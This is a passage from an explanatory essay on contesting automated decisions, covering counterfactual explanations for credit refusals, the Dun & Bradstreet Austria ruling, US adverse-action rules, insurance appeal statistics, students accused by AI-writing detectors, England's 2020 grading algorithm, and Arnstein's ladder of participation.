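Another test used a model trained on data that left out everyone under 35. The typical young adult then had to move some factor by at least 66 percentiles to gain approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on people of all ages. Both models approved the same share of applicants overall. A young applicant could not discover this difference from a refusal letter, however clear. To find it, the lender would have to audit its model across many applicants.

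### Advice that doesn't work

When several explanations are true, the organisation chooses which to give. In the law school example, one student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the student needed an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades. With a cruder measure, the student needed a grade average of 8.4, which is absurd because grade averages normally stop at about 4. Less obvious choices of measure could also steer people. The lender in the loan example might prefer to cite income, because citing the missed payment could require it to investigate a disputed record.

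Both groups of researchers suggest giving people several options. Ustun and colleagues call a list of these options a *flipset*, and each option involves changing a different combination of factors. In one of their examples, a person could get credit either by making a payment of $790 or by making a smaller payment and changing some spending habits.

Following the advice can also change another factor in the score. Suppose the loan applicant moves to another city for a job that pays 60,000. The years at the address fall to zero, the score is 120 − 30 + 0 = 90, and the lender refuses again. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift in research, associated with Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, from finding the closest data that would get a favourable decision to finding the action that takes the least effort after accounting for its effects on other factors.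 This requires a causal model of people's lives, which Wachter and colleagues thought would be extremely hard for organisations to build and explain. Ustun and colleagues propose simpler protections. The lender could list the factors that must stay the same, or recommend a slightly larger change than necessary.

Advice can also become outdated, because recourse assumes a fixed model and lenders update theirs. Suppose the applicant stays put and takes a year to reach an income of 60,000, but meanwhile the lender cuts the weight on income from 2 to 1.5. The new score is 90 − 30 + 15 = 75. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a stated period, but it would then have to lend to some people its newer model classifies as too risky. At the least, it could tell applicants how long the advice is reliable.

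### What people want from an explanation

According to the studies reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, people generally find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than a list of the most important factors, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit a person's needs may be worse than such a list. People also prefer personalized advice to generic advice. They benefit more from ruling out certain changes, or saying how much they could change a factor, than from ranking the factors by priority.

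*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) questioned the usual practice of judging explanations by mathematical measures such as closeness. It compared those measures with the preferences of 20 online workers, then reported a two-day study of how 41 people chose between explanations in realistic credit scenarios. The paper proposed a model in which people consider whether a change is acceptable to them as well as how far it is from their present situation, and give some factors more weight than others. In the loan example, an applicant who cares for a parent might rule out any job in another city before comparing the remaining options.

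These findings are mostly about what people prefer or find satisfying. An applicant might be satisfied with clear, personal advice to earn 20,000 more and still not notice the payment wrongly recorded as missed. Researchers could better test whether explanations help people contest decisions by planting a mistake in some participants' records and counting how many find it.

### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling

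In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known in the case as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, but Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, contrary to the assessment behind the refusal.

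A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, held that the company had already complied, even though it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again in Vienna, and the court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should give her the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

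In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

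However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the proposal of Wachter and colleagues, who had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

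Under the ruling, CK's right to verify her data comes from her general right of access to them, not from her right to an explanation. If the company's actual assessment differed from the favourable score it gave her, the company must explain the difference.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. The judges rejected this rule because the interests have to be weighed case by case, and said the weighing should not leave the person with no information.

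This prevents a company from deciding for itself what it can keep secret, but it can take years. The 2025 ruling came more than five years after the 2019 decision, and it sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long. The right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation may try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

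### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have a longer-standing duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that the letter must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

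The reasons can still be very brief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes these rules. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to name factors they actually considered, but not to explain how or why a factor counted. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

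It allows lenders to choose the reasons by more than one method. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 46,000, 0.2 missed payments and three years at their address. The applicant in the loan example falls 24 points short of them on missed payments, 12 on income and 5 on address. Another method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. If their averages are 55,000, 0.4 and four years, the applicant falls 30 points short on income, 18 on missed payments and 10 on address. Missed payments therefore come first on the list under the first method, and income comes first under the second. The letter could name all three factors, but if there were 50, the choice of method could determine whether the applicant hears about the false record.

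A short reason can be better than a counterfactual for finding a mistake. If the letter named a missed payment, an applicant who has never missed one would see at once that something is wrong. They wouldn't see this if the letter gave only a target income. But the reason doesn't show how much the missed payment mattered or what else would help. The lender could cover all three uses in a few lines by listing the recorded data, naming the missed payment as the largest problem, and adding that the applicant would have scored 90 without it and needs 100.

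Monthly complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to *Credit Reporting* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Goodwin. The most common complaints concerned inaccurate information. Complaints are not confirmed errors, so errors may not have increased as much.

Vague or standardised reasons can also mislead applicants about what to change. The CFPB's sample form lists 23 reasons and one open-ended option, according to JD Supra, and a lender may be tempted to tick whichever is nearest. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and sufficient income, because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason.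 The journal answered that this would be inaccurate, and suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income. An applicant told "insufficient income" might look for a higher salary when a longer contract or work permit would help more.

The CFPB once had firmer guidance for automated systems. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In a second circular, it added that lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons don't match the real ones (CFPB, 2023). The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

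The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB's Withdrawal* argues that lenders must still follow the law or risk private lawsuits. The centre represents consumers, but the bankers' journal took a similar view of accuracy in its mortgage example, more than a year after the withdrawal. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement of how the rule applies to complex models, and they may worry less about the CFPB enforcing it.

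According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, since 21 July 2026 the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact. Under this principle, a neutral-looking rule may be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The main changes Cooley lists do not concern refusal letters, so applicants may still learn that the lender took into account how long they had lived at their address. But they can no longer use Regulation B to challenge that factor on the ground that it disproportionately excludes, say, one ethnic group.

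Colorado's new law goes further than the federal rules. Organisations that use automated systems in important decisions must give people additional information within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. People can also see the personal data used, ask for corrections and request human review. Lenders may use their federal notices to meet the disclosure requirement if those notices also satisfy state law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

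### Gaming and copying

The risk that people will game the system is a weak reason not to help them correct facts, though organisations often resist giving explanations because of it. An applicant who learns that a missed payment is on record still has to prove the record wrong. Discovering that a model relies on race, and objecting to it, is not gaming the system either.

The objection is stronger when people use an explanation to change their own data, but even then it depends on the factor. Ustun and colleagues distinguish factors that are causally related to creditworthiness, such as income, from those that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. An applicant who earns more has become a safer borrower, which is what the lender wants, while one who tidies up a social media profile has not. Years at an address may fall in between, since an applicant could move away but keep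 using a parent's address. The lender can ask for proof or drop the factor.

A lender could also prevent gaming by relying on factors that people cannot change, and Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that such factors may make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate. But this would take away people's recourse, so honest applicants could not improve their results.

The strongest case for secrecy is fraud detection. If the insurer told clinics how similar two bills must be before its software flags them, a dishonest clinic could alter its bills just enough to be paid twice. But the insurer could keep that threshold secret and still tell the patient which two bills it treated as one operation, which would be enough for the patient to point out that the bills were for different knees.

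Competitors might also use explanations to copy a model, which is easy if the model is simple. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up three weighted factors could work out its entire approval rule by solving three equations, using three exact answers from the loan table. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the German Schufa credit score. They suggest calculating how many answers someone would need to reconstruct a model, so that its owner can judge the risk. Larger models generally require many more answers. The lender could also round its advice up, telling the applicant that an income of 65,000 would be enough when 60,000 would do. This would make copying harder and leave the applicant some margin, but the applicant would be told to earn more than the model requires.

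## Appeals and second looks by a human

Even if the denial letter explains that the software treated two knee operations as one, the patient still has to know that an appeal is possible, file it in time, obtain the surgeon's notes and manage without the money until the insurer answers. If the appeal then goes to a clerk who sees the same "duplicate" code, the claim is denied again despite all this work.

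### From denial to reversal

Few patients appeal denied claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, covers insurance that people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in 1,000. Insurers upheld about two thirds of the denials that were appealed, so they reversed roughly one in every 900 denials overall.

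Many of the other denials were probably correct, and not all of them left a patient with a bill. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate bills. A clinic can sometimes fix an administrative problem by sending a new claim, but the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one.

People appeal more often when an insurer refuses prior authorization, the American term for approving treatment in advance. Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

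The US health department's Office of Inspector General examined decisions that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers made in June 2024 about care after a hospital stay. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients appealed 18 per cent of denials for nursing homes and won 95 per cent of those appeals. Another of its reports, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that appeals succeeded much less often for rehabilitation centres and long-term care hospitals. The table combines these figures with appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) to show outcomes for every 1,000 denials.

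| Type of denial | Appealed | Reversed, at least partly | Never appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 997 |
| Medicare Advantage, all advance requests, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 885 |
| Nursing home, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 820 |
| Rehabilitation centre, June 2024 | 310 | 133 | 690 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 360 | 130 | 640 |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in HealthCare.gov plans. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7 per cent doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter. The rules also let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals,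 so an insurer that reports reversing no denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

These figures don't show at which step people gave up, but one reason is probably that they didn't know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure. Among people with HealthCare.gov or similar plans, only 34 per cent knew they could. Even patients who had appealed to their insurer and lost took only about 4 per cent of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

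The need for more evidence can also make appeals harder. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked the necessary documents, which usually means the patient needs a doctor to send more. The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that insurers refused some requests for lack of documentation even though the records already in the file were sufficient. In such cases, an appeal may only require someone to read the file.

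### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer correctly reverses 80. Its reversal rate is 80 per cent, yet 920 of the 1,000 wrong denials (92 per cent) stand. The reversal rate therefore doesn't prove that appeals work, as the insurer might claim, or that most denials are wrong, as a critic might.

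The critic wrongly treats the people who appeal as typical. If the 20 denials that the insurer upheld were correct, patients appealed 8 per cent of the wrong denials but only about 0.2 per cent of the correct ones, so a wrong denial was 36 times as likely to lead to an appeal. One would expect this if patients have some idea of whether they are right, as someone with scars on both knees does.

To find out how many errors an appeal system corrects, one needs the error rate as well:

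share of errors corrected = appeal rate × reversal rate / error rate

If 1 per cent of denials are appealed, 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, and 10 per cent of all denials are wrong, then appeals correct 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 per cent, of the wrong denials. This calculation assumes that every reversal is correct. The error rate must be estimated from a source other than appeals, ideally a random sample of all denials.

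For its 2022 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General drew such a sample, selecting 250 advance refusals and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, all issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the files and estimated that 13 per cent of the advance refusals and 18 per cent of the refusals to pay were for requests that met the rules. In an earlier study of appeals from 2014 to 2016, the same office had found that insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the denials that people challenged. That reversal rate would have been a poor estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong.

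According to the audit, insurers refused 1.5 million advance requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If the 13 per cent error rate held that year too, about 195,000 refusals were wrong, and appeals corrected at most 44 per cent of them. Insurers also refused 56.2 million payment requests, which are the closer parallel to the knee claim, and reversed 258,524 of those refusals on appeal. At an error rate of 18 per cent, appeals corrected less than 3 per cent of the wrong refusals. The real share may be higher, because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer can settle disputes outside the formal appeals process.

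A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer recognised a mistake. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the denial themselves. That could help explain the nursing home figures, which are hard to attribute only to documents that happen to turn up. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials issued by naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

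Whatever the insurers' reasons, denials that they almost never defend mainly affect people who don't appeal. Of every 100 nursing home denials, about 83 stood. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing home stay in 2023, so even if an insurer approved care for everyone who appealed, it could save up to about $1.3 million on those 83 patients, minus whatever it spent on their care elsewhere.

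### Waiting while the decision stands

Patients who appealed a nursing home denial waited six days on average for an answer, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, which summarises the inspector general's findings for the nursing home industry. Many spend that time in a hospital bed. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's warning that extra days in hospital raise the risk of infections and falls, and that brain injury patients who wait longer for rehabilitation tend to recover less function.

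For this reason, whether the decision takes effect during the appeal can matter more than whether a right to appeal exists. Suppose an insurer stops paying for a nursing home that costs $300 a day. The patient needs 30 more days, and an appeal takes 30 days with an 80 per cent chance of success. A patient with $9,000 to spare can pay the bills and will probably get the money back. A patient with an equally good case but only $3,000 must leave after ten days. If that patient wins, the insurer refunds the ten days, but the patient has still missed 20 days of care. Frances Walter, whose insurer followed nH Predict's estimate, eventually won, but by then she had spent her savings.

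If the insurer instead had to keep paying until it decided the appeal, both patients could stay. The insurer would also have a reason to decide quickly, because each day of delay would cost it money. When the denial stands during the appeal, the insurer saves money by delaying, at least until it loses.

Suspending decisions also has drawbacks. Some people would appeal a correct denial just to get another month of care, and an insurer could rarely recover the money from them. Suspension also works best when there is an existing arrangement to preserve. A patient already in a nursing home can stay there. But if a patient is still waiting for a place, suspending the refusal amounts to granting the request, so a fast decision is probably the better protection. The knee claim is easier because the operations are over, and the clinic only has to wait to collect the bill until someone has read the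 notes.

### Students accused by AI detectors

Universities face similar questions when software flags a student's essay as AI-written. Many use a detector from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the detector looks for highly predictable patterns of language and was trained on AI-generated text and genuine student writing.

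The detector reports the percentage of the text that it classifies as AI-generated, which is easy to misread as the probability that the student cheated. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University near New York, says his professor told him there was a 100 per cent probability that AI had written his essay, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish report based on an interview in The Times.

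The probability that a flagged student used AI depends on how many students use it and how often the detector flags honest work. Turnitin has put its false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for essays it scores as at least one-fifth AI-written. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector flags 85 of these along with 1 per cent of the honest ones. Nine of the 94 flagged students would be innocent. If it flagged 10 per cent of the honest essays, 90 of the 175 flagged students would be innocent.

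The false-alarm rate may be far higher for some writers. A Stanford study found that detectors flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers, according to *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list of court cases kept by GradPilot, a company that sells essay checks. The study did not test Turnitin, and the essays were short English-test answers, so the figure may not apply to coursework. Even so, a panel can learn little about an individual student from a single advertised error rate. The same list reports that the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the maker of another detector, which had advertised 98 per cent accuracy when its product was right about 53 per cent of the time.

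Some universities treated the score as almost enough evidence on its own anyway. Australian Catholic University recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated, but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. That share isn't the detector's false-alarm rate, because the university may have cleared some guilty students for lack of proof and penalised some innocent ones. The university has since dropped the tool. At the University of Melbourne, the student union's advocacy service told Farrago, the student magazine, that many allegations in 2023 rested only on the score. The university says it requires staff to consider other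 evidence before they report a student.

The Australian Catholic University case also shows how much harm an accusation can do before anyone rules on it. One nursing student waited six months for the outcome, and her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university had in effect imposed part of the penalty before reaching a decision. It could have released provisional results and withdrawn them if it found against her.

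### What an accused student can show

Students can rarely prove that they did not cheat, but a record of the writing process comes close. GradPilot describes a student at the University of California, Davis, who cleared his name in 2023 with the edit history of his document. Earlier drafts, notes and sources can serve the same purpose. A student who wrote the essay in one sitting, or in a program that keeps no history, has less evidence through no fault of their own.

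Good records don't guarantee that a student will succeed within the university. *AI and academic misconduct*, published by the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a postgraduate who submitted earlier versions of an essay and the correct sources for references that appeared to be invented. The university still found against the student. In another case in the same publication, a student pointed out that the detector had flagged an earlier essay, which the university then accepted as the student's own work. The university rejected the student's appeal, but the ombudsman upheld the student's complaint.

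Many universities question the student about the work in an oral examination, or viva. This adds evidence that the detector didn't have, but it tests memory and composure as well as authorship. One international student complained that the viva took place too long after submission for them to remember the work well, and the ombudsman upheld the complaint (OIA, *AI and academic misconduct*, 2025). What a student says can also become evidence against them. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student who told a panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because they were not a native English speaker. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers.

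Some accusations are correct. In one case described in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the ombudsman rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in the viva to using AI on a dissertation without declaring it. According to OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, the ombudsman still receives few complaints about AI, although universities report a growing number of cases internally. As with health insurance, the students who complain may not be typical of those accused.

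### How courts have ruled

Newby's case shows how little independent review an appeal can provide. He is autistic and had written the essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. After Turnitin scored it at 100 per cent, his professor reported him to the academic integrity officer, who found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later.

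In January 2026, a New York judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and that the officer had failed to consider results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human. She also found that letting the same person decide the appeal made the right to appeal meaningless. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on his own experience and the essay's content.

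The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin works or who wrote the essay. The two favourable detector results were weak evidence because they came from the same kind of tool, but they showed that at least one detector was wrong, which should have prompted the officer to look for better evidence. Dagens PS reports that it took Newby 14 months from the accusation to get a proper second look and cost his family more than $100,000, but few students would spend that much to avoid a workshop.

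Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, had a much fuller hearing and lost. The university accused him of using AI in an eight-hour exam that forbade it. He sent a 35-page defence and appeared with an advocate before a panel of five staff and students, where he could question witnesses. Graders testified that his answers closely matched text from ChatGPT. According to *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026), the panel pointed to his irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and did not rely on detector scores. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

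The hearing gave Yang a real chance to answer, but part of the evidence was the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and nobody seems to have measured how often they are wrong. The panel also stopped his advocate from generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to test the university's comparison. The expulsion took effect long before the courts finished. As a result, he lost his immigration status and his right to stay in the country, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). A court victory in 2026 could not easily have restored them.

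Other rulings have also depended on the rest of the evidence and on the procedure. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the highest administrative court in the Netherlands cleared one student whose thesis contained AI-invented material but not two others. Dubai's top court upheld a student's dismissal in October 2026 because, despite doubts about detectors, there was other evidence, such as fabricated references (Ali, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*). GradPilot lists lawsuits against Yale and the University of Michigan as still pending. Judges in both cases denied a preliminary injunction, which can delay a penalty until the case is over.

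Taking an appeal to a different reviewer can be enough to overturn a decision without going to court. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F for assignments allegedly written by AI. Appeals to the accusing professor and the department chair failed, but an appeal to a group of four deans succeeded (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

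### England's exam grades in 2020

Individual appeals could do little to fix England's 2020 exam grades, because the fault lay in the design of the grading system. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the exam boards a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to keep teachers from inflating grades. For each subject at each school, the algorithm calculated a spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in order of rank.

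In a class of 20, for example, the school's past results might allow two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The pupil ranked third would get a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A and the pupil had never scored lower. In most classes the teacher's predicted grade did not directly affect the result. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' grades because there were too few past results.

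When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils could appeal only through their school. The school could argue that somebody had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure, or that its past results were a poor guide because of an unusual event or major change. It could not dispute the ranking. Nor could it argue that a pupil was better than the school's earlier pupils, and no reviewer had the power to change a grade for that reason.

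Pupils also had little time, because they had to meet the conditions of their university offers by 7 September. Just before results day, the government promised that pupils could use mock exam marks in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. After days of protest, it abandoned the algorithm's downgrades on 17 August, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

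The reversal applied without an appeal, so it reached pupils whose schools would never have filed one. It was also crude, because pupils with generous teachers gained along with those whom the algorithm had treated unfairly. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to almost two fifths. Some popular university courses had already filled their places. A better appeal system might have separated the two groups of pupils, but with some 280,000 lowered grades and three weeks to go, it is hard to see who would have heard the cases.

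### Who should have to find the mistake

The best argument for appeals is that the affected person often knows something that nobody else does. If a clinic recorded the wrong knee, an auditor who compares the bill with the file will agree with the denial of the claim, because both contain the error. Only the patient can say that the two operations were on different knees. Similarly, an accused student knows where to find the drafts of the disputed work.

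Appeals rely on the person with the most at stake, and often the least time and money, to find the organisation's errors. People who are ill, or who write poorly in the organisation's language, are less able to do this. An organisation can also reduce the number of appeals just by making them more tiresome, then cite the low number as a sign of satisfaction.

Automatic second review removes that burden. Medicare Advantage has it only after a patient's first appeal, so it doesn't reach the nearly nine in ten refusals that nobody appeals. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested the prospect of independent review makes insurers examine first appeals more carefully. This may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials than Medicaid and HealthCare.gov insurers, who face no such automatic check, but the programmes differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only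 suggestive.

An insurer could instead send every denial to a second person. A reviewer as good as the claims clerk with the full file would catch 70 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 5 per cent of correct denials. Among the 10,000 denials in the earlier example, that reviewer would overturn 700 wrong denials instead of 80, but the insurer would also pay 450 claims that it shouldn't. At four minutes a file, the work would take about 670 hours. If the reviewer saw only the first decision and a score, the insurer would pay for those hours and gain almost nothing.

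A random audit takes less staff time and estimates how often denials are wrong overall. If the insurer picked 500 of the 10,000 denials at random and spent half an hour on each, it would need 250 hours and find about 50 errors. The audit would directly help fewer people than appeals do, but it would show that about 10 per cent of all denials are wrong, give or take 2.6 percentage points, and auditors could see what the errors have in common. In the 2022 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General traced most of the wrong refusals to pay to employees who overlooked something, such as a document, and to software that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly.

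An audit only helps the other 950 patients if somebody acts on it. The inspector general can recommend changes but can't reopen anyone's claim, while an insurer can. Once an audit or a single appeal shows that its software confuses left and right knees, the insurer can search its records for every pair of bills it mixed up the same way and pay those patients without waiting for them to appeal.

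## Consulting workers, patients and students about the system itself

If the insurer had consulted surgeons and patients before buying the software, one of them might well have asked whether it could tell a left knee from a right one. The insurer might then have had no old claims to search through. Suppose the software wrongly denies 1,000 claims by confusing the two. Appeals might overturn only 80 of those denials, as in the earlier example, but asking about the problem before the purchase could have prevented all 1,000.

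Consulting workers, patients or students about a system can be as empty as asking a clerk to approve a denial, and it also gives the organisation something to cite in defence of every later decision.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known way to judge group consultation comes from American city planning. In the 1960s the US housing department ran the Model Cities programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, and expected cities to give residents access to the planning. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they gave people over the result. The table applies her ranking to the insurer.

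| Rung | What people get | What the insurer might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation, therapy | Persuasion or "treatment" presented as participation | Invite patients to a sales talk and list them as advisers |
| Informing | Facts, with no channel for a reply | Announce the software in a letter |
| Consultation | A chance to give an opinion | Survey patients about the software |
| Placation | Some influence, but too few votes to win | Give patients two of nine committee seats |
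| Partnership | A negotiated share of the decisions | Agree the rules for denials with a patients' group |
| Delegated power, citizen control | Most of the votes, or full management | Let patients hold most seats on the board that approves software |

Arnstein classed informing, consultation and placation as "tokenism", although she thought the first two could be legitimate first steps. She objected that people at these levels have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was itself participation in planning. They then asked for a show of hands on whether residents wanted things like a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

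Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This consultation was not merely nominal, because what the residents said changed the outcome, but they had no power to insist on the change. The ladder ranks the power people can rely on, not how much they influence a particular plan.

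Arnstein listed other limits of her ladder. Neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out obstacles such as racism, distrust and lack of knowledge. A higher rung also isn't always better, since few patients would want to manage an insurer's software and many would settle for a reliable way to stop its worst mistakes.

### How asking a group becomes a formality

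Organisations often consult people too late. Suppose an insurer consults patients after signing a contract that costs $2 million to cancel. Before it signed, patients only had to persuade it that another product was slightly better. Now the same objection, though just as sound, has to show that the other product is better by more than $2 million.

People may also have to answer without knowing what else is possible. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most didn't know their options, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was one. Similarly, if the insurer asks patients about the wording of its denial letters, they will suggest better wording. They can't be expected to propose that a person read both sets of surgical notes first if nobody has told them that this is affordable.

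*The urban right to AI* (2026), which applies the ladder to city technology, argues that consultation is not enough if the organisation alone sets the agenda, controls the data and chooses how to measure success.

People who have spotted a real problem may be unable to argue their case without technical help. At a meeting in Providence, black residents noticed that the city planned four playgrounds for the white part of an evenly mixed neighbourhood and two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical account of land costs that most of the residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents threatened to protest and won five of the eleven seats on the planning committee. They also got more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners.

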